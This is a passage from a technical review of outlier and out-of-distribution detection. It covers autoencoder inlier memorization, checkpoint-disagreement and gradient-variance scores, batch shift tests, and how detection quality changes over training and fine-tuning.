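Most of the autoencoder's improvement comes from the option of not training. Without the angle check, its average was 0.760, barely above the 0.758 from full training. So on some datasets an untrained network ranked the outliers better than a trained one, contrary to what the inlier-memorization effect predicts. Isolation Forest, an older method that uses random decision trees and no gradient descent, scored 0.762 in the same comparison. Early loss is a useful signal, but on average it is not much better than signals unrelated to learning speed.

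### A theorem about the window

None of this work establishes how long the effect lasts. *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect* (Kim and Kim, June 2026) states a theorem about the effect's duration. Dongha Kim, who co-wrote it, also worked on ODIM and ALTBI.

The theorem assumes that the data form clusters. Each example is the sum of a cluster center, a small variation and, for outliers only, a further displacement:

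$$x_i = \mu_{g(i)} + \xi_i + o_i$$

The variation $\xi_i$ has length at most $\varepsilon_c$. Inliers have $o_i=0$, and outliers make up at most a fraction $\rho$ of each cluster. If $\delta$ is the distance between the two closest centers, an outlier is "well-separated" when its displacement is longer than $\delta + 2\varepsilon_c$. An outlier halfway between the two closest clusters would not qualify.

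The theorem applies to an autoencoder with one hidden layer and no biases, $F_W(x)=A\,\phi(Wx)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Gradient descent trains only the encoder weights $W$, and the decoder weights $A$ stay fixed. Under some further technical conditions, there is a learning rate and two times, $T_1$ and $T_2$, between which every well-separated outlier has a larger reconstruction error than every inlier. If all the outliers are well-separated, the AUROC is 1 throughout this window.

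In the proof, the network first learns one output for each cluster, close to the cluster's center. Suppose every output is within .10 of the right center, and error is the distance between an example and its output. An inlier .05 from its center then has an error of at most .15. An outlier .50 from its center has an error of at least .40, because the network reconstructs it as a typical member of the cluster. Later in training, the outputs may start to fit individual examples, and the proof no longer guarantees a gap between the errors of inliers and outliers.

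The bound on $T_1$ falls as the smallest cluster grows, so the window can open sooner. The bound on $T_2$ rises when the clusters are tighter, further apart and more equal in size, when there are fewer outliers, and when the starting weights already reconstruct the cluster centers fairly well. Greater distance between clusters lengthens the window but also raises the displacement that an outlier needs to count as well-separated.

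The technical conditions cannot all hold if there are at least two clusters and a well-separated outlier. The proof assumes that when an input moves, the output moves at most $c$ times as far. Let $\nu=\varepsilon_c+\rho\varepsilon_o$, where $\varepsilon_o$ is an upper limit on the outliers' displacements. To keep the output for a well-separated outlier near its cluster's center, the proof requires $c$ to be less than $\tfrac12-2\nu/\delta$. But the outputs for the two closest centers must be within $2\nu$ of those centers, so they are at least $\delta-4\nu$ apart. This requires $c$ to be at least $1-4\nu/\delta$, which is twice the limit. A finer analysis might avoid the conflict, but as it stands, the theorem describes a plausible mechanism and does not guarantee a window.

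### Simulations of the window

Kim and Kim's simulations do not depend on the proof. They generated 2,000 points on a plane in three clusters whose centers were at least 16 units apart, with outliers scattered at least 10 units from every center. They trained both layers of an autoencoder for 1,000 epochs and defined the window as the longest run of epochs with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

This autoencoder's hidden layer had 32 units for inputs with only two coordinates, so it didn't have to compress anything. A gap in reconstruction error is therefore hard to attribute to the hidden layer being too small to represent the outliers.

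Each row of the table is a separate experiment with its own baseline, so only the two windows within a row are comparable:

| What changed | From | To | Window in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outliers | 3% | 25% | 391 → 94 |
| Spread within clusters | 1.0 | 4.0 | 372 → 193 |
| Largest cluster relative to smallest | 1:1 | 27:1 | 596 → 462 |
| Error of the starting weights on the cluster centers | 0.40 | 0.60 | 472 → 362 |

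All four changes shortened the window, as Kim and Kim predicted. Changing the share of outliers shortened it most and also lowered the best AUROC at any epoch from 0.968 to 0.929. Looser clusters lowered the best AUROC from 0.975 to 0.944. The worse starting weights did not lower the best AUROC, which was about 0.96 with either set of weights.

The result for unequal clusters points to a problem with rare but normal examples, which Kim and Kim suggest the model may treat as outliers when they form a small cluster. Maini and colleagues found the same confusion with small classes of labelled images, and removing the labels does not resolve it.

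### Results on real data

Kim and Kim tested two changes to ODIM and ALTBI on ADBench, a collection of 57 outlier-detection datasets, most of them tabular. First, they replaced some of the raw inputs with embeddings, the internal representations of a large pretrained model, hoping to make the inlier clusters tighter. Second, they started from an average of the weights over 50 preliminary updates, which they expected to capture the inliers' structure.

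Together, the changes raised ALTBI's average AUROC from 0.757 to 0.766 and ODIM's from 0.751 to 0.757. ALTBI's result was the best in the comparison, although the figures for 22 competitors came from an earlier study rather than new runs.

Weight averaging accounts for about half of ALTBI's gain, but probably not for the reason Kim and Kim give. Each update keeps 99.9% of the previous average. If the average starts at the random initial weights, those weights still make up about 95% of it after 50 updates ($0.999^{50}\approx .95$), so it can't reflect much of the inliers' structure.

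Embeddings made a much larger difference on some images. In these tests, one class of images is normal and the others supply the outliers. On CIFAR-10, ALTBI's AUROC rose from 0.576 with raw pixels to 0.888 with embeddings and weight averaging, while weight averaging alone had no effect. Kim and Kim's explanation is that backgrounds dominate the differences between raw images, so pictures of the same kind of object don't form a compact cluster.

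The exception was SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where ALTBI's AUROC fell slightly from 0.592 to 0.581 and ODIM's hardly changed. According to Kim and Kim, the pretrained model's embeddings did not form compact clusters for these images. Learning order therefore depends on how an example is represented as well as what it shows. A picture of a truck among pictures of dogs may be no harder to reconstruct than the dogs until the representation groups the dogs together.

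The averages include a few datasets where the outliers tended to have smaller losses than the inliers. Unmodified ALTBI scored only 0.349 on Wilt, 0.385 on Vertebral and 0.411 on Yeast for this reason, compared with almost 1 on several others, including Musk and Satimage-2. ADBench's outliers are often a minority class from an existing dataset, and that class may not be scattered or far from the rest. If its members are similar to one another or close to the middle of the data, a model could reconstruct them early.

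### Late, but not permanently hard

These experiments support a weaker claim than Adila and Kang's. Outliers in the training set are often learned late, but they do not have to stay hard to learn. On Cardio, the overlap after 500 updates shows that the model does eventually learn them. In a dataset where this happens, the outliers would be in the hard-to-learn region of a map that covers only the window, and would move towards the ambiguous region as training continued.

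How far the outliers drift depends on the data and the length of training. Zhang and colleagues trained an autoencoder on Cover, where fewer than 1% of the examples are outliers, and found that the mean outlier loss stayed above the mean inlier loss for the whole run. A longer run might have closed the gap, but outliers this rare might also stay harder to learn for as long as anyone is likely to train.

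In the Shuttle experiment, however, detection held up when the training data excluded outliers, presumably because the model had no outlier errors to correct. This result comes from only one dataset and one autoencoder, but the experiment is closer to Adila and Kang's own set-up.

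## Scoring unseen inputs with checkpoints saved during training

Running a new input through the saved checkpoints, from earliest to last, produces a trajectory of the model's outputs. Adila and Kang's trajectories tracked the true label, but a new input's true label is unknown, so its trajectory has to track something else.

### What to record at each checkpoint

Suppose a classifier with the labels cat, dog and bird receives a photograph of a bicycle. Five checkpoints predict, in order, bird, dog, bird, dog and dog. The finished model predicts dog, so the first and third checkpoints differ from it. The simplest trajectory to record is whether each checkpoint's prediction matches the finished model's.

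The probability of the predicted label gives more detail. If the five checkpoints give "dog" probabilities of .25, .45, .35, .50 and .55, the mean is .42 and the standard deviation is .11. These are the same as confidence and variability, except that they use the final prediction instead of the true label. Other options are the gap between the two most probable labels and the entropy.

A gradient trajectory records how sensitive the output is to each part of the input at each checkpoint. Two checkpoints can assign the same label to an input but have different gradients. For example, both may label an image "dog", one because of the wheels and the other because of the grass behind them.

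All of these methods take more computation than scoring inputs with only the finished model. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists the highest class probability and the entropy as standard detection scores for a single classifier. Using a trajectory is worth the extra computation only if it detects out-of-distribution inputs better than these scores do.

### Weighting disagreements by when they happen

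Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) present the best-developed method of this kind in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*. They designed it for selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer. The aim is to reject inputs the model would get wrong while accepting as many others as possible.

Number the checkpoints from 1 to $T$, and let $f_t(x)$ be the label that checkpoint $t$ predicts for input $x$. The disagreement indicator is

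$$a_t = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } f_t(x)=f_T(x)\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The idea is that inputs the model gets right tend to behave like training examples, which settle on their final label and stay there. A disagreement is therefore more suspicious at a checkpoint where few training examples still disagree. Let $e_t$ be the share of training examples that disagree at checkpoint $t$, and $v_t=e_t(1-e_t)$ the variance of the indicator across them. Rabanser and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a quantity strays far from its mean, to bound the chance that a training example disagrees:

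$$P(a_t=1) \le \frac{v_t}{(1-e_t)^2}$$

If 4% of training examples disagree, the bound is 4.2%. The exact answer is 4% by definition, so the inequality isn't really necessary, but it explains why the method uses $v_t$ as a weight. Since $v_t$ fell steeply at first and then more slowly in their experiments, they replaced it with a simple curve of that shape:

$$v_t = 1-t^k$$

In this formula, $t$ has to be the fraction of training completed. With $k=0.05$, the value that worked best, the weight falls from .109 a tenth of the way through training to .034 halfway through and .005 at nine tenths.

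One way to score an input is to take the weight at its last disagreement, but a single random flip late in training can change that a lot. The average over all disagreements is steadier, and it gave better results:

$$s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_t v_t\,a_t}{\sum_t a_t}$$

The model answers if the score is above a threshold and declines otherwise. If every checkpoint predicts the final label, the model always answers.

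The average has an odd property, which appears in this invented example with ten evenly spaced checkpoints:

| Input | Disagrees after this much training | Average score (low = reject) | Later sum score (high = reject) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles early | 10%, 20% | .093 | 0.3 |
| Keeps changing | 10%, 50%, 90% | .049 | 1.5 |
| One late change | 90% | .005 | 0.9 |

The second input disagrees wherever the third one does and at two other checkpoints as well, yet its average score makes it look safer. Its early disagreement has a large weight, which pulls the average up. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, replaced the average with a sum in which every disagreement counts against the input:

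$$g(x)=\sum_t \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{k} a_t$$

The last column of the table uses $k=1$, and values of $k$ from 1 to 3 worked best. The later version also covers numerical predictions, such as house prices, by replacing the indicator with the distance between a checkpoint's output and the final output.

### How well it rejects errors

In their main 2022 experiments, Rabanser and colleagues trained VGG16, an image classifier, for 300 epochs and saved a checkpoint every 50 batches. They set each method's threshold so that the accepted images had a given error rate. At 1% error on CIFAR-10, the checkpoint-based average score accepted 86.4% of the test images, while the final model's highest class probability accepted only 79.1%. Self-adaptive training accepted 86.1%, but it changes the loss function to teach the model when to abstain, whereas the checkpoint method leaves training unchanged.

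The advantage over final confidence was much smaller in the later experiments, which used ResNet-18 and the sum score. On CIFAR-10, when the model answered 90% of the images, its accuracy was 96.5% with checkpoints and 96.4% with final confidence. On the harder CIFAR-100, the figures were 80.4% and 78.2%. In 2022, the CIFAR-10 gap at the same coverage had been almost one percentage point. It is hard to say whether the new network or the new score was responsible for the change. Evidently, though, the 2022 margin does not carry over to every classifier.

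Saving thousands of checkpoints is unnecessary, since 25 to 50 gave competitive results in both versions. Rabanser and colleagues found that 10 were enough when the model rejected no more than about a third to a half of its inputs. Which checkpoints are kept also matters. In the 2022 version, using only the last tenth of them raised the CIFAR-10 error at 90% coverage from 1.83% to 1.93%, still well below the 2.78% for final confidence. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the same restriction raised the error from 0.55% to 0.73%, which removed about two thirds of the advantage over final confidence.

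### Likely errors and unfamiliar inputs

If an input belongs to a new class, every label the model can give it is wrong, so an ideal error detector would reject it. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* points out, however, that most earlier selective classification methods assume deployment inputs come from the training distribution. A score that finds errors among ordinary CIFAR-10 images may miss errors on images of other things.

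Detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs seem to favor different scores. Rabanser and colleagues tried three OOD detectors as error detectors on CIFAR-10, where accepting every image would have left an error of 6.07%. With about 90% of images accepted, the error was 2.67% for an energy score, which combines all the model's raw outputs, 2.93% for a score based on distance from the training classes, and 6.01% for ODIN, a modified version of final confidence. ODIN was therefore almost useless for finding errors. The checkpoint method left an error of 1.83%. This comparison shows that OOD detectors can be poor at rejecting errors, but not whether an error detector is good at finding OOD inputs.

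Rabanser and colleagues tested this in 2025 with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using SVHN as the OOD data. The disagreement scores separated CIFAR images from SVHN images, and also ordinary test images from adversarial ones. But SVHN's house numbers are far OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles, and the researchers name no competing detector when discussing the experiment. They call the evidence preliminary. Rabanser repeats the caution in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, writing that more work is needed to determine whether the approach can reliably detect OOD inputs. One reason is that OOD inputs are less well defined than errors and differ from the training data to varying degrees.

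Theory also suggests that disagreement between checkpoints would miss some unfamiliar inputs. In the kernel model, the output for a held-out input with a similarity of 0.3 to each of 100 training examples rose smoothly from 0 to 0.33. A positive output always gives the same class, so the checkpoints would never disagree on this input. Its predicted label would change only if random variation between training batches pushed the output across zero. The label's probability would be a better signal, because it would stay near 0.67 while a familiar input's approached 1.

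An input that resembles a training class other than its own is harder to flag with either score, because its predicted label can settle as early as a familiar input's and with as high a probability. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can converge to the wrong label.

They also tried the variance of the highest class probability across checkpoints, with more weight on late changes, but it did not reliably beat the average disagreement score. Their analysis of a simple two-class model shows where this kind of score can fail. If the last few checkpoints are scattered around a central set of parameters with covariance $C$, the variance of the probability is at most about

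$$2\,p^2(1-p)^2\,x^\top C\,x$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true label. The last factor is large when $x$ points in a direction where the checkpoints differ a lot, often because little training data constrains the model there. That favors detection of unfamiliar inputs. But $p^2(1-p)^2$ is tiny whenever the model is very confident, and it is the same for $p=.99$ and $p=.01$, so a confident mistake varies as little as a confident correct answer.

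The two factors can also change in opposite directions. In a model without a bias term, doubling every value of an input with $p=.9$ makes $x^\top C x$ four times as large, but it also raises $p$ to about .988, and the bound as a whole falls by a factor of 14. An extreme input can therefore look steadier than an ordinary one.

### Variance of Gradients

*Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2020) proposes a gradient-based score, usually shortened to VoG. VoG is one of the methods in the H-CAT benchmark, but it can also score unlabelled inputs because it can use the predicted label.

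For an image, the calculation starts with the model's raw output for one label, before the model converts its outputs to probabilities. If $A$ is that output and $x_i$ is a pixel, then $\partial A/\partial x_i$ is how much the output would change with a small change in the pixel. The method averages this over the color channels and repeats it at $K$ checkpoints. Writing $S_{t,i}$ for the result at checkpoint $t$ and $\mu_i$ for its mean over the checkpoints, the score is

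$$\mathrm{VoG}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(S_{t,i}-\mu_i\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels. Suppose a pixel's gradient is .2 at all three checkpoints. It contributes nothing. If its gradients are −.3, .1 and .5, the mean is .1, the squared differences add up to .32, and multiplying by $\sqrt{1/3}$ gives .18. The last step is to subtract the average score for the image's class and divide by the standard deviation for that class, because some classes have higher scores than others.

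A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) calculated VoG for labelled text by taking gradients with respect to these embeddings, instead of pixels, at each checkpoint. For new, unlabelled text, the predicted label could replace the true one.

Agarwal and colleagues tested OOD detection on MNIST-C, which contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. VoG had an average AUROC of 85.4%, ahead of seven other methods but behind an autoencoder (89.9%) and an autoencoder combined with a second, competing network (95.9%). Both autoencoders require training a separate model. VoG's results varied less across corruptions than the plain autoencoder's, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points compared with 18.5. However, corrupted digits count as in-distribution under the usual convention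 for images.

A second experiment is more useful because it includes a single-checkpoint baseline. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and compared VoG with the highest class probability on five OOD datasets: CIFAR-100, random noise and three collections of photographs. The table gives AUROC in percent, with VoG first and the single-checkpoint baseline second:

| Network | CIFAR-100 | Random noise | Average of all five |
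|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 89.0 / 80.9 | 88.2 / 78.1 | 91.4 / 85.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.6 / 86.8 | 85.1 / 92.7 | 89.8 / 86.8 |
| DenseNet | 93.1 / 91.4 | 88.2 / 95.8 | 91.5 / 92.8 |

Averaged over the three networks, VoG beat the final-confidence baseline by 2.6 points. VoG's results hardly varied between networks, so the size of its lead depended mostly on the baseline. VoG helped most where the baseline performed poorly, and it was slightly worse on average on DenseNet, where the baseline was strongest. But on CIFAR-100, the OOD dataset most similar to the training data, VoG beat the baseline with all three networks.

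### Do unfamiliar inputs have high or low scores?

Among ordinary test images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, those with the highest VoG scores at the end of training had the highest error rates, and many showed their subject from an unusual angle or against a cluttered background. Agarwal and colleagues expected OOD images to have high scores too, and tested this on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside ImageNet's thousand classes, chosen because classifiers make confident mistakes on them. About 30% of these photographs fell in the top quarter of scores and 24% in the bottom quarter. This is only a weak tendency, since about 25% would fall in each quarter if the scores were unrelated to unfamiliarity.

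Their detection tests imply the opposite. To treat OOD images as the positive class, they multiplied the VoG scores by −1, which ranks the lowest scores first. The AUROCs in the table are therefore consistent with OOD images having lower gradient variance than familiar ones.

One possible explanation is that VoG depends on both the size of the gradients and how much they change. Gradients of .02, .04 and .06 change in the same proportions as .2, .4 and .6, but their variance is a hundred times smaller. If a network responds weakly to unfamiliar inputs, as Katie Kang and colleagues found in its later layers, the gradients could be small at every checkpoint, and the image would have a low score even if the model's prediction for it was unstable. ImageNet-O might differ because its photographs were chosen to provoke a strong response.

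OOD images with low scores would count as easy on VoG's own scale of difficulty, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Adila and Kang's hypothesis. In practice, a detector with an AUROC of 85.4% drops to 14.6% if its user gets the sign wrong, and someone who has never seen the OOD inputs has no sure way to choose the right sign.

The link between VoG and error also depends on when in training the checkpoints were saved. Agarwal and colleagues calculated one score from the first three epochs and another from the last three. Images with high scores had lower error rates than images with low scores early in training, but higher error rates by the end. Their explanation is that the model's early changes mostly concern easy examples, whose gradients therefore vary most, while later changes concern the difficult ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the early pattern appeared only with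 a lower learning rate.

Mixing early and late checkpoints could therefore cancel part of the signal. The last three checkpoints were enough to give a stable ranking. The reversal concerns errors on familiar test images, and a model's ability to detect OOD inputs can change differently over training.

### Alarms for single inputs

A detector raises an alarm when an input's score crosses a chosen threshold. Suppose it does so for 80% of OOD inputs and 10% of ID inputs, and 1% of all inputs are OOD. Out of 10,000 inputs, it would flag 80 of the 100 OOD inputs and 990 of the 9,900 ID inputs. Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms, or about 7%, would be correct.

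In general, if $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

For half its alarms to be correct at the same hit rate, the detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.8%. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. If in-distribution and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of .93, which is higher than VoG's average on either benchmark. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the area under the precision–recall curve is particularly informative when OOD inputs are rare. That area still has to be measured on data with a realistic share of OOD inputs, and about half the images in Agarwal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests were OOD.

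Another difficulty with using error-detection scores to find OOD inputs is that they also flag mistakes on familiar classes. The ResNet-18 in the 2025 experiments got 7.1% of CIFAR-10's test images wrong. If 1% of 10,000 inputs again came from new classes, a perfect error detector for this model would flag all 100 OOD inputs and about 703 ordinary mistakes, so about 12% of the flagged inputs would be OOD. This is an excellent result for selective classification, because the model should have declined to answer in all 803 cases, but most of the alarms would mislead someone trying to find out whether the data have changed.

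### Comparing batches

A batch of inputs can reveal a shift that can't be detected from any single input. The user scores a set of held-out in-distribution inputs and a batch of new inputs, then tests whether the two sets of scores could plausibly come from the same distribution. Unlike shift tests that retrain a model, this test requires no new training.

The reference set must be data that the model did not train on. A network that has fitted its training set gets almost all of it right, so its predictions there can be more stable than on any new data. Even a new batch from the same distribution could then look shifted if its scores were compared with training scores.

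The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice. For every possible threshold, it compares the share of scores below the threshold in each group, and its statistic is the largest difference:

$$D=\max_s\left|F_{\text{new}}(s)-F_{\text{ref}}(s)\right|$$

With $n$ new inputs and $m$ reference inputs, a difference is significant at the 5% level when $D$ is above about $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/(nm)}$. For 500 new inputs and 10,000 reference inputs, that is .062. The detector from the previous example raises alarms for 80% of OOD inputs and 10% of ID inputs, a difference of .70. If 9% of a batch is OOD, the expected difference from the reference is about .09 × .70 = .063, just enough to be significant. If only 1% is OOD, the expected difference is .007, and detecting it would take almost 38,000 new inputs even with an unlimited reference set. So batch tests help most when a substantial part of the data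 has changed, such as after a hospital replaces its scanner.

Agarwal and colleagues applied a two-sample t-test to VoG scores, though for label errors instead of OOD inputs. They shuffled 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels and compared 10,000 shuffled examples with the other 40,000. The shuffled examples had a mean score of .85 (standard deviation .75), and the others had a mean of .62 (standard deviation .54). The difference in means was about 29 times its standard error (p < .001). But if the scores were normally distributed, a random shuffled example would outscore a random clean one only about 60% of the time, so the score would detect a large group of mislabeled examples very well but individual ones poorly.

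For many inputs, every checkpoint's prediction matches the final one, so their disagreement scores are tied at zero. The usual significance threshold assumes no ties. A permutation test avoids this problem by pooling all the scores, repeatedly dividing them at random into groups of the original sizes, and counting how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to both higher and lower scores, so it works even if nobody knows which way unfamiliar inputs will shift them. That makes VoG easier to use on batches than on single inputs. A significant result does not reveal the cause, because a batch with more blurred photographs or more members of a difficult class would also have different scores. A system that tests one batch a day at the 5% level will also raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

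### Storage, computation and newer comparisons

The main alternative that also compares several models is a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different starting points. Rabanser compares the costs. The table applies that comparison to ten ensemble members and ten checkpoints, and adds VoG with three:

| Method | Training runs | Models to store | Work per new input |
|---|---|---|---|
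| Final confidence | 1 | 1 | 1 prediction |
| Disagreement, 10 checkpoints | 1 | 10 | 10 predictions |
| VoG, 3 checkpoints | 1 | 3 | 3 predictions, each with a gradient |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 predictions |

Storing the checkpoints of a small image classifier takes little space. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so each checkpoint is about 45 megabytes and 50 of them take up about 2.2 gigabytes. A language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 14 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 700 gigabytes for 50. Running the checkpoints in parallel on an input avoids most of the delay, but the total computation still grows with the number of checkpoints.

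Checkpoints from one run are also less varied than an ensemble. Rabanser describes them as samples from around one solution, whereas separate runs can reach quite different ones. In the 2025 tests, both methods were about equally good at rejecting errors, and combining them usually gave the best results. Rabanser also warns in the thesis that checkpoints may become nearly identical in very large networks or under some learning-rate schedules, leaving few disagreements to count. If the training data change partway through, early checkpoints may disagree with the final model because they learned a different task. This is a particular concern for language models, whose developers often change the data mix towards the end of training.

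Another way to use late training is stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which replaces the final parameters with their average over the last part of a run. A variant called SWAG also samples models from around that average. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ensembles of these models on OOD detection and found that the best method depended on the dataset and the model. On QM9, a dataset of molecules, ensembles of SWAG models beat ordinary ensembles, but ensembles of plain SWA models did better still. An SWA model also takes up no more space than a single checkpoint.

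Detectors are hard to compare fairly on current benchmarks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) uses the OpenOOD framework to test detectors on models trained in many different ways. It cautions that the detectors' default settings usually suit a standard training recipe, which can bias the results. Checkpoint scores add more settings: how many checkpoints to use, which part of training they come from, how to weight them and, for VoG, whether a high or low score counts as unfamiliar. Tuning these on OOD examples would make detection look better than it would be on an unexpected kind of input.

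In some recent work, computing a "trajectory" requires no saved checkpoints. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) follows an input through the successive layers of one trained vision model and measures how unusual its path is compared with those of ID inputs. Adding this measure to final-layer scores brought broad gains, along with some neutral and negative results. Like checkpoint methods, this approach uses information beyond the final output, but it requires only one stored model.

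## How detection changes from early to late training

If OOD inputs stay hard to learn while ID inputs become easy, the gap between them should widen during training, and a detector should work best at the end. Researchers can test this indirectly by running an ordinary detector at successive epochs. The test is indirect because the detector does not use the true label. If the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label, the detector rates the input as more familiar even though the classifier still misclassifies it.

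### A peak before the end of training

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, followed detection through training and found that it was better at an intermediate stage than at the end. Their main network was DenseNet-101, an image classifier, which they trained for 100 epochs. They used the energy score, where $f_c(x)$ is the raw output for class $c$:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

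Raw outputs of 8, 1 and 0 give an energy of −8.0, and outputs of 3, 2 and 1 give −3.4. Higher energy means a less familiar input.

Zhu and colleagues mainly measured FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 reached a good level around epoch 60 and then got worse. The test loss was still falling, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. After epoch 60, the network grew more confident about both ID and OOD images, and their energies overlapped more. Zhu and colleagues also found that detection was better at an intermediate stage than at the end of training with other learning-rate schedules, another architecture and CIFAR-100.

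Some of the comparisons are between a run's best checkpoint and its last, which exaggerates the effect. Even if detection only fluctuated at random, the best of many checkpoints would nearly always beat the last. The curves over whole runs are better evidence because they show a trend.

Accuracy is a poor guide to when detection peaks. When Zhu and colleagues used accuracy to decide when to stop training early, DenseNet-101's FPR95 hardly changed (37.8% instead of 38.3%), but WRN-40-4's rose from 58.5% to 67.6%.

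### Recovering the earlier ability

Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical ID images, which the network still misclassified around epoch 60 and learned only later. Under the kernel model, if a truck photographed from an odd angle resembles an unfamiliar object more than it resembles other trucks, fitting the truck could make the network more confident about both.

Someone who has only the finished model cannot go back to epoch 60. Unleashing Mask tries to recover the earlier ability by making the network forget the atypical images. It begins by switching off a small random share of the weights and measuring the average loss on the training data. The damage should affect atypical images most, so this loss, $b$, stands in for the loss of a network that has not yet learned them. The method then trains the original network further with the objective

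$$\mathcal{L} = \bigl|\ell(f)-b\bigr| + b$$

where $\ell(f)$ is the network's current loss. Above $b$, this works like ordinary training. Below $b$, the gradient changes direction and pushes the loss back up.

With $b=0.6$, roughly the value in an ImageNet experiment, a network with a loss of 0.01 has an objective of 1.19. The objective reaches its minimum of 0.6 when the loss has risen to 0.6, a typical probability of about .55 for the true label ($e^{-0.6}\approx .55$). The atypical images should be the first to become misclassified as the loss rises, so the method does not have to identify them.

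Forgetting can also reduce accuracy. A variant of the method therefore leaves the weights unchanged and learns which of them to use for OOD detection, while the full network continues to classify images. The table gives percentages for the energy score, averaged over several OOD datasets:

| Training data | Network | AUROC | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Finished model | 92.1 | 42.7 | 94.0 |
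| CIFAR-10 | After forgetting | 93.7 | 33.3 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | With selected weights | 94.0 | 30.7 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Finished model | 76.3 | 78.5 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | After forgetting | 76.2 | 74.1 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | With selected weights | 75.6 | 72.2 | 74.9 |

The CIFAR-10 results are good because selecting weights cuts FPR95 by 12 points without reducing accuracy. The CIFAR-100 results are much less convincing. FPR95 improves by four to six points, but AUROC does not improve, so the gain at that threshold comes with worse ranking elsewhere. Forgetting also reduces accuracy by ten points.

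Zhu and colleagues used SVHN to decide how many weights to switch off, so the method needs some OOD data in practice. The choice may not have to be exact, though, since target losses below 0.6 also improved detection on ImageNet.

### Is memorization the cause?

Forgetting atypical training images improved detection of far OOD inputs but not near ones. For the CIFAR-10 network, it lowered FPR95 from 57.1% to 41.6% on textures and from 59.1% to 46.3% on nature photographs from iNaturalist. On CIFAR-100 images, which are much closer to the training data, FPR95 stayed at 54.6% and AUROC fell slightly. When CIFAR-100 was the training set and CIFAR-10 was OOD, forgetting reduced AUROC from 75.3% to 66.1%. If fitting atypical images made a network overconfident about similar unfamiliar ones, forgetting them should have helped most with near OOD.

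Zhu and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They took networks from epoch 60 and trained them further on small sets of either typical or atypical images, selected by loss. Typical images gave a higher AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, but the difference was never more than 5.3 points, and both kinds of training produced poor detectors. DenseNet-101's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was between 81% and 86% after this extra training, compared with 92% for the ordinary finished model. Training on only a few hundred images seems to have lowered AUROC more than the choice of images did.

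Some of the atypical images could also be mislabelled. Under 0.5% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, but that could still be up to about 250 of its 50,000 training images. The smallest atypical set had only 200 images, and the epoch-60 network got 3.5% of them right. Memorizing wrong labels may harm detection more than memorizing unusual but correctly labelled images.

Later training may even help some detectors. As a classifier trains, its internal representations of each class tend to gather around a single point, which is called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues in which stronger collapse improved OOD detection but worsened generalization to OOD data. In their own tests, detectors based on class centers and decision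 boundaries did better with stronger collapse and those based on gradients did better with weaker collapse, so the best epoch for one detector may be a bad one for another.

The evidence that detection peaks partway through training is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it does. Atypical images may contribute to the later decline, but the near-OOD results are hard to explain if these images are the main cause.

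### Language models before and after fine-tuning

Language models can be better at detecting out-of-distribution text before fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model, usually on labelled examples. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for 10 epochs, trying three training objectives, and measured how far the model's representation of each new text was from those of the in-distribution (ID) data. With all three objectives, detection based on this distance got worse over the course of fine-tuning, even as accuracy on the ID task improved.

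How detection changes during training depends on what makes the text unfamiliar. The table gives AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a text is from the nearest class center and adjusts for how much the data vary in each direction. The fine-tuned models were trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| ID data | OOD data | Pretrained model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
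| 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussions | RTE, a set of inference problems | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| IMDB film reviews | Sentences from SST-2, another sentiment dataset | 0.996 | 0.893 |
| News in some categories | News in other categories | 0.550 | 0.877 |

In the first two rows, the OOD text comes from a different dataset. A pretrained model already puts such text in a cluster of its own, according to Uppaal and colleagues. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into separate classes, and OOD texts end up between the classes, where they are harder to recognise.

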